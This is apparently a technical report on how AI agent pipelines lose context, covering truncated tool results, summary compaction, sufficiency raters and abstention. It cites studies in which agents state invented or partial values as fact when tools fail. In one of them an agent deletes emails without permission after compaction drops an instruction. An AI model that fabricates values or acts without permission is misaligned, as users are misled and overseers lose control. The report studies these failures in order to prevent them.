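A correct tool result can lose text before it reaches the model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. Its harness, the software that runs the tools and assembles the model's input, cut every long tool result at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut broke the data's format. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, so lack of space was not the reason for the cuts.

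The fields in these results always came in the same order, so the cut removed whatever was near the end. When results were cut, an early list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in 4.7%. The agent diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early list, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the later one.

A controlled test did not reproduce the errors that clipping appeared to cause. Sehgal and colleagues put the cut back into a repaired harness and kept everything else the same. The agent found the culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. The cut increased its tool calls by 28%. Reversing the order of the fields, so that the cut removed the culprit from every listing, raised that increase to 43% but still caused no errors. The culprit was the busiest process on the machine, so it also appeared at the top of other tables.

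Another cause of lost context is harder to notice and offers no such second route. In a trace from a real deployment, the cut deleted all 128 records of the relevant kind. The agent was right in 0 of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 without it, which suggests the cut hurt accuracy, but there were far too few runs to be sure. The more useful finding for an audit is that accuracy can stay level while the pipeline destroys evidence, and that tool calls may rise before accuracy falls.

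Fixed cuts are also a default in common software. Two of the seven agent frameworks the researchers examined cut tool output by position. One kept the first 500 characters, and the other removed the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters.

A harness has to shorten some results, but it can cut between whole records, mark the cut and keep the rest available. In one run in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the model received 512 characters of a 26,684-character result while the harness kept the full text. The marker's wording also seems to matter. *TurnCost* (2026) found 518 truncation markers among 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents. The agent's next step was a narrower query 76.9% of the time when the marker suggested how to recover the missing text, for example by searching for a specific term, and 44.0% of the time when the marker was bare. Only 50 markers were bare,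 however, and the records don't show whether the agents found the missing text.

Clipping can also affect the logs that a team would use to investigate it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports an inconclusive test of a 30,000-byte limit on tool output. The logs had kept only 2,000-character previews, which weren't enough to determine whether the limit had ever cut anything.

### Histories that a summary replaces

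When a long conversation nearly fills the context window, many agents have a model summarise it and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The limit on detection applies here because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose one of the shop's customers mentions early on that their laptop is opened, and another mentions that theirs is still sealed. If both summaries read "customer wants to return a laptop", no detector given only the summary can determine which customer needs the rule for opened electronics.

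Most measurements of this loss track users' instructions, which are easier to check than facts. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two by the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Each summary was written from the previous one, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest tested, dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

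Despite this, two of the models scored about the same on the tasks regardless of how often they summarised. The agents could recover their progress by re-reading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A benchmark score can therefore stay high even when instructions have been lost.

It is less certain how much ordinary users lose. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. It dropped 6% of constraints about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept only 17%. The researchers used a harsher test, inserting constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), often stitched together from unrelated conversations,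 and they relied mainly on smaller open-weight models. The 81% figure is probably closer to normal use, but the constraints that are lost can matter a great deal.

Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for permission before acting. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

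Keeping the full history in a file only partly solves the problem. *You don't need long context* (2026) argues that agents can finish long tasks without holding everything in context, if they can look up what they need. But an agent has no reason to look up an instruction it no longer knows about. Wang and colleagues instead had a separate program extract the constraints and attach them to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

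Ordinary tests can miss this kind of loss for weeks. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and finding the cause took more than a week.

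### Letting a program decide whether to answer

No audit finds every fault, and a search service will sometimes be down, so the pipeline needs a rule for what to do when required context is missing. A program can apply that rule without involving the model.

The simplest version is a fail-closed check just before the model call. If the policy section of the prompt is empty, the code returns a message that the returns policy is unavailable instead of calling the model. This needs no confidence score, and a check that caught every loss would more than double the running example's average score. It would also block every question about returns during an outage, so the team should decide which context each kind of question requires. For example, an answer about returns needs the policy, but one about laptop colours might go ahead without the product records.

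Such a check confirms only that something arrived, so it would pass the wrong content, such as the policy on shoes or a worldwide count labelled "Ireland". A program could instead act on a status line that the agent is told to emit, but that relies on the model's judgment again.

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter design for systems whose users can't check the answers, based on work Wu led at Apple. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but it never produces the value. Ordinary code matches the request to one of a fixed list of question types, and the user confirms the question in plain language. Code then builds the database query, and the database computes the answer. If the request fits no question type, the system declines and offers the nearest questions it can answer.

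Wu calls this structural abstention. If the shop's staff asked about laptops returned from Ireland, the code would look up "Ireland" in a list of valid countries and, if it was missing, refuse to answer instead of returning a misleading zero. Statistical abstention, by contrast, produces a candidate answer and then estimates whether to trust it, as with a confidence threshold.

The design can also detect questions that have no single right answer. In one of Wu's examples, a manager asks for total sales across two classes of store, but some stores belong to both, so adding the two figures would count them twice. A model that wrote its own query would probably return a believable total, while Wu's system prompts the manager to choose one class.

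It doesn't remove every error. If the person who wrote a question type chose the wrong table, every answer of that type is wrong. If yesterday's returns never reached the database, the code will correctly add up incomplete data. Wu reports no accuracy figures and acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that users are better off with visible refusals than with fluent mistakes.

In *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a related system. A language model extracts facts from documents and plans each query, but plain code looks up the answer and abstains if no stored fact fits. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions follow templates and combine facts from several articles, the system answered 92.2% of questions, and 93.8% of those answers were right. On HotpotQA, where the questions are freer, it got only 17% of all questions right, compared with 47% for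 a language model with ordinary retrieval.

The cost of errors changes this comparison. On HotpotQA the structural system answered about 37% of questions, so about 20% of all its responses were wrong. If ordinary retrieval answered everything, 53% of its responses were wrong. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the averages are about −1.7 and −4.3 points per question. The structural system does less damage, but both would do better to say nothing. On the templated questions it scores about +0.35. (The test counts only exact matches as right, so it probably overstates the errors of both.)

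Ren and colleagues also tested questions whose documents were incomplete. The system abstained on 34 of 35 unanswerable questions but correctly answered only one of 95 answerable ones. A system can achieve high abstention accuracy by refusing nearly everything. Structural abstention suits questions about a shop's refund amounts and return counts, because the same few recur and a wrong number is expensive. It would refuse most of the open questions customers ask about long documents.

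### An audit in order

The order matters because the later steps rely on records that the earlier ones create.

1. List every step between the source of the context and the model. For each step, read the code that handles errors, timeouts and empty results, and look for places where it returns an empty list or a default value. Mark each piece of context as required or optional for each kind of question.
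2. Log the final prompt exactly as the model receives it, along with the retrieved passages and the length of each tool result before and after shortening. Keep the raw results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that once a system overwrites its records, nothing remains from which to restore the lost material.
3. After every deployment, run a query whose source document is known. LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* recommends a health check that fails if this query fails, or if the search index is empty or smaller than expected.
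4. Compare each tool's written description with its schema. Move permitted values, formats and ranges into the schema, make the lists complete, and have a validator return the permitted values when it rejects a request.
5. Run the three-call probe on every filter that matters. For a suspicious zero, search for a record that certainly exists, such as a known return from Ireland. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the query without its filter, but a large unfiltered count doesn't prove that the filtered zero is wrong.
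6. Replay long tool results from the log through the code that shortens them, and check which fields survive. Cut between records, mark each cut, and tell the model how to get the rest.
7. Write down the facts and instructions that a long conversation must preserve, and check for them after the first summary and after the tenth. Store them separately if they disappear. Include sessions that have been idle, since a test that always starts a new conversation would have missed the Claude Code bug.
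8. Add a fail-closed check for each piece of required context, with a message that gives the true reason. Deliberate fault tests can later confirm that the check works.
9. Estimate the loss rate by reading a random sample of logged prompts alongside the sources they should have drawn on. If 50 of 1,000 have lost their context, the true rate is probably between 4% and 6.5%, below the 9.1% at which the running example's assistant would do better to stop answering altogether. Repeat the estimate whenever the search service, a tool or the harness changes.

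## Judging whether retrieved passages are enough to answer

A fail-closed check that looks for an empty policy section will let through the policy on returning shoes, because the section isn't empty. Catching that loss requires reading the passages alongside the question and judging whether they are enough to answer it. Joren and colleagues precisely define when context is sufficient, and a language model can apply their definition.

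### Sufficiency, relevance, entailment and truth

Context C is defined as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. Sufficiency is easy to confuse with relevance, entailment or truth.

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage explaining that mistyped addresses cause this error is very relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory. Relevance is also a property of a single passage, while sufficiency is a property of the whole set, a distinction that *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*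 (2026) takes from the law of evidence. For example, if one passage puts opened laptops under "schedule B" and another says schedule B allows 14 days, the system needs both to tell a customer the time limit for an opened laptop.

An entailment check tests whether the context supports a particular answer. Context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, so a system can check sufficiency before it has an answer. Suppose an answer key lists Leeds as John Smith's birthplace, and the only passage describes a different John Smith, born in York. The passage is sufficient even though it doesn't entail the key's answer. Sufficient context can still be false, as when a worldwide count is labelled "Ireland".

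The definition lets a reader combine facts but not invent the links between them. Knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to say where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it clear that the country is France.

### A model that rates the context

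Joren and colleagues labelled many cases by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with a question, its passages and one worked example. They told the model to list the smaller questions a reader would have to settle, including any assumptions in the original question and any arithmetic. The model then answers each one and outputs 1 if the passages are sufficient or 0 if they are insufficient. The worked example asks when the publisher of a railway safety booklet ceased to exist. A reader can learn from one sentence that the publisher was the British Railways Board and from another that the board operated until 2001, so the label is 1.

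The rater agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, and on 87.0% without the worked example. Two other methods did worse even though they had the reference answer. Searching the passages for the answer's text reached 80.9%, and an entailment model reached 82.6%. The entailment model missed over a quarter of the sufficient contexts, which fits the difference between the two definitions.

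With only 115 cases, the rater's true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. Its published precision and recall imply about four mistakes in each direction. If we treat it as a detector of lost context, that means a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If every loss in the running example left the context insufficient, abstaining whenever the rater flagged the context as insufficient would raise the assistant's score from 0.225 to about 0.43 points per question, compared with 0.475 for perfect detection.

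A smaller rater, the 24-billion-parameter model FLAMe, reached 87.8%. It processes the passages in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the context sufficient if any one piece is. This saves computation, but it can miss an answer that depends on two pieces, as in the schedule B example.

### How models of 2024 used insufficient context

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to sort questions from three benchmarks and gave the questions to leading models of the time. Adding retrieval made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

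A fall in abstention can be appropriate, because retrieval makes many questions answerable. Gemini's 100% abstention rate was on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the rater found the context sufficient for 77.4% of them. A model that abstained only on the rest would abstain on 22.6% of the questions, close to Gemini's 18.6%.

The models' wrong answers are better evidence of a problem. Five models abstained on 50–73% of the human-labelled cases with insufficient context and answered 15–40% wrongly. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The 66.1% figure covers only questions for which retrieval didn't return enough information, and these may be harder.

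On the three benchmarks, the large models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context, but only 8–23% of such questions in the human-labelled cases, which depend more on their context. Some correct answers came from parametric memory, some from lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others from combining memory with a fragment of evidence. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages described this as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, but they didn't link the game to Mickey's series, so the model had to make that connection itself.

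For this reason, Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining every time the rater finds the context insufficient. Under Chow's rule, the strength of their argument depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0.5, the threshold for answering is 33%, so a system should answer questions it has a 35–62% chance of getting right. At the shop's penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, and abstaining on all such questions is better than answering them all.

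Even at a penalty of 9, though, abstaining on all of them is not the best policy, because the average covers very different questions. A model may be almost certain of Dante's birthplace but only guessing which of two bands has more members. If the passages answer neither question, both get the same sufficiency label, so the system needs a second signal to tell them apart.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

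Joren and colleagues added the model's rating of its own answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. That many calls to commercial models would be expensive, so they asked those models for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the higher probability.

A logistic regression then combines the two signals. With c for the model's confidence and s for the sufficiency label (1 or 0), the estimated chance q of a right answer satisfies

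log(q / (1 − q)) = w₀ + w₁c + w₂s.

The weights come from questions with known answers, and the system abstains when q is below its threshold.

Suppose the fitted weights are −3, 6 and 1.5, and the shop's assistant should answer only when q is at least 90%. If the model is 80% confident, q is 96% with sufficient context and 86% without it, so the assistant should answer only when the context is sufficient. If the model is 99% confident, q is 95% even without sufficient context, so the assistant should answer from memory. The label therefore gives the two groups of questions separate thresholds for the model's own confidence, 62% with sufficient context and 87% without it.

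This method was usually more accurate than confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from several articles, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when it answered only the questions it was surest of, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, a harder benchmark of the same kind, the method did not improve Gemma's accuracy, which was only 18.4%, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

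A later method, *SURE-RAG* (2026), compares a candidate answer with each passage. It labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficient, then subtracts a penalty from its score for uncertainty, including disagreement between passages. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and the remaining score is high enough. Because this method tests a particular answer, it is closer to entailment. It can detect contradictions between passages, but not an error that no other passage disputes.

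### Later models

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 300 of the questions depended on pages added to the game's wiki after the researchers had fixed their search collection. An abstention counted as correct only if it acknowledged that the information was missing. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

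The two studies measured different things, although this result looks like the reverse of the 2024 one. The falls in 2024 covered all questions, including those that retrieval had made answerable. The 2024 scoring also grouped "invalid question" with "I don't know", whereas Thakur and colleagues separated abstentions from premise denials, which are answers that claim without evidence that something doesn't exist. For example, Qwen3 32B's answer was that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item" and would give 0 armour points, when it gives 4. If we count denials as abstentions in Thakur and colleagues' results, the average still rises, from about 50% to 70%.

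Some recent models are useful but far from perfect at detecting missing evidence. With retrieval, GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 70.3% of the unanswerable questions and declined only 2.4% of the answerable ones. Those rates are more than good enough to make its abstentions worthwhile in the running example. Gemini 3 Flash's correct abstention rate rose from 3.7% without retrieval to 71.3% with it. However, neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

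The models got worse at abstaining when they retrieved more. When they could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In a separate comparison of 11 models, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and used it to answer. A second search can recover a missing policy, but it can also return similar passages that the model mistakes for the missing policy.

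Irrelevant passages can also stop a model from answering from memory. In *MuninAI* (2026), a search often missed the right document and returned abstracts of others. Qwen3.8 abstained on 49.8% of questions when given these abstracts and on 4.0% when given no documents, and its overall score fell by 0.176. If errors do little harm, a system should be allowed to ignore poor passages and answer from memory, as long as it tells the user so.

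How a system stores its context also affects whether it abstains. *Cartridges++* (2026) tested models on questions about documents they had not received, with other documents from the same field in memory. The prompt never mentioned abstention. The models abstained on 36–98% of questions when given the full text of those other documents, no text, or a version shortened by standard compression, which drops part of the stored context. They abstained on at most 10% with a different kind of compressed memory, called a Cartridge. A team that compresses its context should therefore repeat its abstention tests afterwards.

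### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

All of these tests concern absent evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared absent evidence with wrong evidence on the same questions, using a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It draws 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and gives the model five passages under four conditions:

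- Supportive: all five places hold passages that contain the answer, with repeats where necessary.
- Degraded: three places hold such passages, and two hold highly ranked passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five passages are highly ranked but lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack the answer.

A program made misleading passages by replacing the right answer with a wrong one of the same type. For instance, a passage about Ram Nath Kovind becoming president of India named Jaime Jarrín instead. This worked for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan checked 200 of the altered passages and found that 13% were clearly broken, but leaving those out slightly strengthened the main result.

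Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). Each ran under five policies, all of which told the model to use only the passages. The first added no advice about abstaining, the second told the model to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, and the third also told it to reason first about whether they had enough.

The other two policies had the model answer a second time from memory. If the model declined to do so or reported confidence below 50 out of 100, the system kept the first answer. Otherwise, the conflict check abstained if the two answers disagreed. The contradiction check used a separate model to see whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory.

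| Policy | Answered, missing evidence | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, supportive evidence | Right answers discarded, supportive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Explicit instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0%, by definition |
| Reason first, then decide | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
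| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

These are averages over three models and two benchmarks. The last column covers only the questions that each model answered correctly under the explicit instruction, so the instruction automatically scores zero there. But compared with no advice, it turned 378 answers on supportive evidence into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been right.

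With the explicit instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions with missing evidence on either benchmark. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered between 13.6% of the questions (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions). On average, 63% of these answers repeated the planted error. Having the models reason first helped only a little, because the passages contained enough information to support a wrong answer.

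The conflict check did better because it could compare the passages with the model's answer from memory, but the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition from memory. The check therefore often rejected a right answer from the passages because it disagreed with a wrong answer from memory. Setiawan tested this explanation on Natural Questions by giving the check the true answer in place of Llama's own. The share of right answers it discarded fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions it answered hardly changed (7.4% to 6.9%). A running system doesn't have the true answer, and if the passage and the model's memory contain the same error, neither check can detect it.

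Suppose the shop's assistant answered questions with misleading passages at these rates, and its conflict check discarded half of its normal answers, both right and wrong. At the shop's costs, the check would be worth using only if more than about 9% of questions had misleading passages. In the running example, 5% of questions lose their context, so the shop should not use the check. Comparing against a more accurate source could change this.

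### Why the studies disagree

The models in the 2024 study often answered when the context was insufficient, while Setiawan's much smaller models almost never answered when evidence was missing. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the smaller model in the 2024 study made more errors than the large ones on most benchmarks.

The prompts probably matter most. The 2024 prompt asked for an accurate answer based only on the search results and didn't mention abstaining. Setiawan's output format had a field for "answer" or "abstain", so the model could see that declining was an option even under the policy without advice.

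Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. With no other change, adding one sentence to the prompt that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. This pilot had only 30 cases, but the effect is very large, and scoring by a second model gave similar results.

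The same test shows a weakness in judging a question as a whole. A customer who asks about the return period and the refund method needs a separate judgement on each. With the instruction in place, the models rarely filled gaps, but they sometimes overstated what the material covered. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". The stricter judge found such overstatements in 17–19% of the covered parts.

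The contexts and scoring differed too. The insufficient contexts of 2024 often held fragments that a model could complete from memory, as in the Mickey Mouse example, and a right answer counted as a success. In Setiawan's missing condition, no passage contained the answer, and any reply except an abstention counted as a failure. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which most models abstained when a passage was incomplete but often invented an answer if the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to cover it. The laptop question carries the same risk, because a model can supply a typical return period from general knowledge.

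In an earlier study, *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024), Wen, Howe and Wang removed the right passage or replaced it with a random one, and told six models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. On answerable questions from SQuAD2, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3.5 abstained on 4% with the right passage, 41% with no passage and 99% with a random one. An irrelevant passage can therefore make a model more likely to abstain than no passage at all. But on questions about particular research papers, GPT-3.5 abstained slightly more with no passage (89%) than with a random one (82%).

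Yes-or-no questions were the hardest. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no medical questions, none of the six models ever abstained when given a random passage. They tended to answer "no" instead. The prompt told them to answer such questions only with "Yes" or "No", and two of the models abstained much more without that instruction. A shop that wants short answers to questions like "Can I return an opened laptop?" should therefore also allow "I can't tell" as a reply.

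### Which losses a sufficiency check can catch

| What happened to the passages | Can a sufficiency check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Nothing arrived | Yes, but ordinary code can do so more cheaply |
| The search returned the policy on shoes | Usually |
| The policy breaks off before it gives any return period | Usually |
| The passages cover the return period but not the refund method | Yes, if it judges each part of the question |
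| The policy gives 30 days for all items, and the exception for opened electronics is cut off | No, because the remaining text supports an answer |
| The search returned last year's policy | No, unless the text shows that it is out of date |
| The policy contains a wrong number | No |

As the missing exception shows, truncation can turn sufficient context into wrong context that still looks sufficient. A more accurate rater would not fix this, because "sufficient" is the correct label for the text it receives. The pipeline has to supply the missing information, either by marking every cut or by retrieving a policy's exceptions together with its main rule. For outdated policies, the shop can store each version's effective date and have code reject any version that a newer one has replaced. A wrong number in the current policy is harder to catch, and the shop would have to compare it with a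 source that doesn't share the error.

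## Handling tools that return nothing usable

An agent often calls a tool for an exact value that the model can't know from training, such as an account balance. If the tool returns nothing usable, the agent should say so, but it might state a value anyway. Tool results seem to be a weak point for agents in general. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models by disturbing four parts of the process, including the user's request and the tool's interface. Disturbing the tool's results did the most damage.

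### What models say when the value is missing

Sethi and colleagues studied tool failures using 1,024 items. The items cover 16 fictional systems, such as banking and stock control, with eight items for each of eight kinds of failure in every system. In each item, the user asks for a value that only one tool can supply. The model has to call the tool on its first turn, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying can't help. The study therefore measures only what the model tells the user.

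A second model sorted the replies into four kinds. For the bank balance that came back as "#Zx!!", an honest report states that the value was unreadable. An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason for withholding the balance. A hedged answer passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted. A fabrication presents "#Zx!!" or an invented figure, such as $4,182.30, as the balance without a warning.

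The dishonest rate is the share of replies that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The researchers left 336 items out of the main results because answering them required something the tool had never offered, so a reply such as "I can't access that" was true.

On the other 688 items, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies 14.10% of the time. Its prompt resembled those of deployed systems and told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure.

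| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Stale data | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that stops before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

None of the 172 replies to signalled failures was dishonest. For unsignalled failures, the average rate of dishonest replies was 18.8%, and redacted values were the worst case at 45.3%. That figure may overstate the harm, because a reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication but misleads nobody about the amount. Reading an empty result as zero counts the same and is much worse. Only one of 5,111 replies was hedged, so a user could not rely on the wording to reveal a doubtful value.

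The model's dishonest rate was 10.17% without the instruction to base its answer on the tool's value. Adding that instruction increased fabrication in this model and in all three of the others tested. Developers commonly use such instructions to keep answers grounded, but the instructions seem to backfire when the tool returns nothing usable. The effect doesn't grow steadily with the strength of the instruction, though, since a stronger version gave a rate of 12.06%.

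Developers who use a ready-made agent framework will probably not find this problem solved for them. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts that came with nine frameworks, and none told the model what to do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result. They tested three of these prompts and found dishonest rates from 12.06% for smolagents to 24.67% for CrewAI, whose prompt most firmly demanded a final answer. (They tested CrewAI's with a simpler procedure, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

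### Requiring a status line

The most effective remedy in the study was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The instruction was to "Set it to FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value", and it came with examples. The rate of dishonest replies fell from 14.10% (97 replies) to 0.87% (6 replies). The addition improved 92 replies and made one worse.

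Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a status to report, worked less well. The rate was 6.54% when the researchers added this instruction to the prompt and 4.51% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool. They conclude that the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering.

That is plausible, but the examples may also have helped. They included errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, which covers most of the failures in the benchmark. The effect also held on eight held-out systems, but those had the same kinds of failure. Kinds not listed in the examples might go unnoticed more often.

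The line also helped less in other people's prompts. With CrewAI's prompt, it reduced the dishonest rate on the held-back systems from 28.29% to 6.09%. The rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

Software can read the status line and retry the tool or withhold the answer. It should treat a missing line as a failure, because 45.8–49.1% of replies without one were fabrications. Some replies correctly reported FAILED but then gave a false explanation, so a shop could discard the model's text whenever the status is FAILED and send a fixed message instead.

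Before adopting the line, a team would need to know how often a model marks a usable result FAILED, but the study reports no test on usable results. Every item had an unusable result, so FAILED was always the right status. At least 99.69% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, but that figure doesn't measure false alarms, because a model that wrote FAILED every time could have scored just as well.

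If the running example's 50 losses per 1,000 questions resembled the benchmark's and each dishonest reply lost 9 points, the line would prevent between six and seven dishonest replies and avoid losing about 60 points. Each false alarm on one of the other 950 questions would give up an answer worth 0.5 points on average. The line is worth using if it causes false alarms on fewer than about 12.5% of good results. With a loss rate of 1%, the limit is about 2.4%.

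These limits are much stricter than the one for a loss detector in the running example (f below about 0.53h), because the model already reports most failures without the line. But they are easy to check. If a team tries the line on 125 results it knows are good and never gets FAILED, the false-alarm rate is probably below 2.4%.

Such a test should include results that are true but surprising, since a model might mistake them for errors. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks in which a working tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. Without any status line, 17 of the 19 models in the main comparison ignored the tool's value in at most 5.5% of tasks. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, ignored it in 11% and 30%.

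A more common fault in Soni's tests was that the model never called the tool, so it never received the supporting context. This happened in 12–29% of tasks, depending on the model. Developers can detect it without a status line by checking the log for a call. They can also force the call, as Sethi and colleagues did.

The evidence for the status line comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is old by late 2026 standards. The three other models showed the same main pattern, but the researchers tested them only without the status line. The judge was a larger model from the same family, and one person checked 30 of its labels, so the exact percentages depend on a judge that itself needs testing. The difference between signalled and unsignalled failures is large enough that modest judging errors are unlikely to explain it.

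### Partial results that look complete

In those tests the tool never returned the value. Agents find it harder to recognise a failure when the tool returns part of what the agent requested. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They made one tool fail in each run and designed every task so that the agent could reach the answer another way.

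Across 2,100 such runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and fabricated in 17.3%. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, including a miscalculation after a successful workaround. This broader definition may partly explain why the agents fabricated in about 15% of runs with a timeout or permission denial, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies to signalled failures.

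The highest rate, 38.3%, was for partial data. In one run, the agent had to find the total revenue in a table. The tool returned half of the rows and no error. The agent added them up and reported $32,000, which was 34% below the true total of $48,750.

The agent's arithmetic was correct, and every number it used came from the tool. The agent could not have corrected the total just by knowing that half the rows were missing, since doubling $32,000 gives $64,000, which is 31% too high. It needed to get the other rows, find the total elsewhere or report that its figure was incomplete.

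Truncation was one of the least harmful failures Sethi and colleagues tested, with a dishonest rate of 3.5%. In their test items, the tool's response was cut off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. A partial table is more dangerous because the model can still use it in a calculation.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger, because in 101 of the 324 runs meant to have partial data, the fault either never occurred or changed nothing. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was 56%.

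To test whether the returned content caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Right answers | Fabricated answers | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

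Replacing the partial data with a refusal cut fabrication by more than half. It also increased the share of right answers, presumably because more agents looked for another way to get the information. The drop in fabrication varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% of runs to zero, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, fell only from 37% to 33%.

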